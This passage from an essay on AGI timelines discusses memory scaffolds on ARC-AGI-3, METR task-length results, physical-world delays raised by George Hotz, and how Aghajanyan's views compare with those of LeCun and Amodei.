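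Developers can work around this by letting the model keep a record of what it has done. GPT-6 Astra got a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, but only with a setup that preserved its reasoning, which suggests that some apparent failures to learn happened because models couldn't remember their earlier work. Unfamiliar game-like environments are a much smaller challenge than months in a job, though. METR measures the length of software tasks that models can complete, based on how long they take people. In May 2026, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks of about three hours, already close to what the panel had expected for the end of the year. The experts' median date for eight-hour tasks, only one working day, was 2030. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities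 relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

Physical work may take longer because of delays that better reasoning can't remove. George Hotz, whose company comma makes a hardware product, writes in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (geohot, 2026) that parts arrive wrong or fail after 20 minutes, a cheap shipment from China spends three weeks at sea, and a chip takes three months to make. Such delays are a serious obstacle to AGI on Dettmers's definition, but matter less on the panel's, which covers only non-physical tasks. They can still slow progress on those tasks indirectly, since a company that wants more computing power has to wait for the chips.

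### Aghajanyan's claims beside these arguments

Aghajanyan has no row in the table because no AGI forecast by him has turned up, but several of his claims bear on the same disputes. Like LeCun, he is interested in learning from more than text, but an early-fusion model still predicts tokens, whereas LeCun wants a model that predicts abstract features of the world. Aghajanyan's scaling law also supports more optimism about larger models than LeCun's view does, since it implies that some kinds of data stop interfering with one another in a large enough model.

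Like Hotz, Perceptron treats the physical world as a central difficulty, but it presents it as one AI can solve. Aghajanyan's remark that Armenia's real challenge is organizational fits the economic record so far, in which capabilities have risen much faster than measurable effects on output or jobs. His 2023 view was that nobody can stop progress. By contrast, Amodei called on the industry to slow down in September 2026, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Amodei's main concern was that AI is increasingly building the next generation of AI, a subject Aghajanyan does not address in his known statements.
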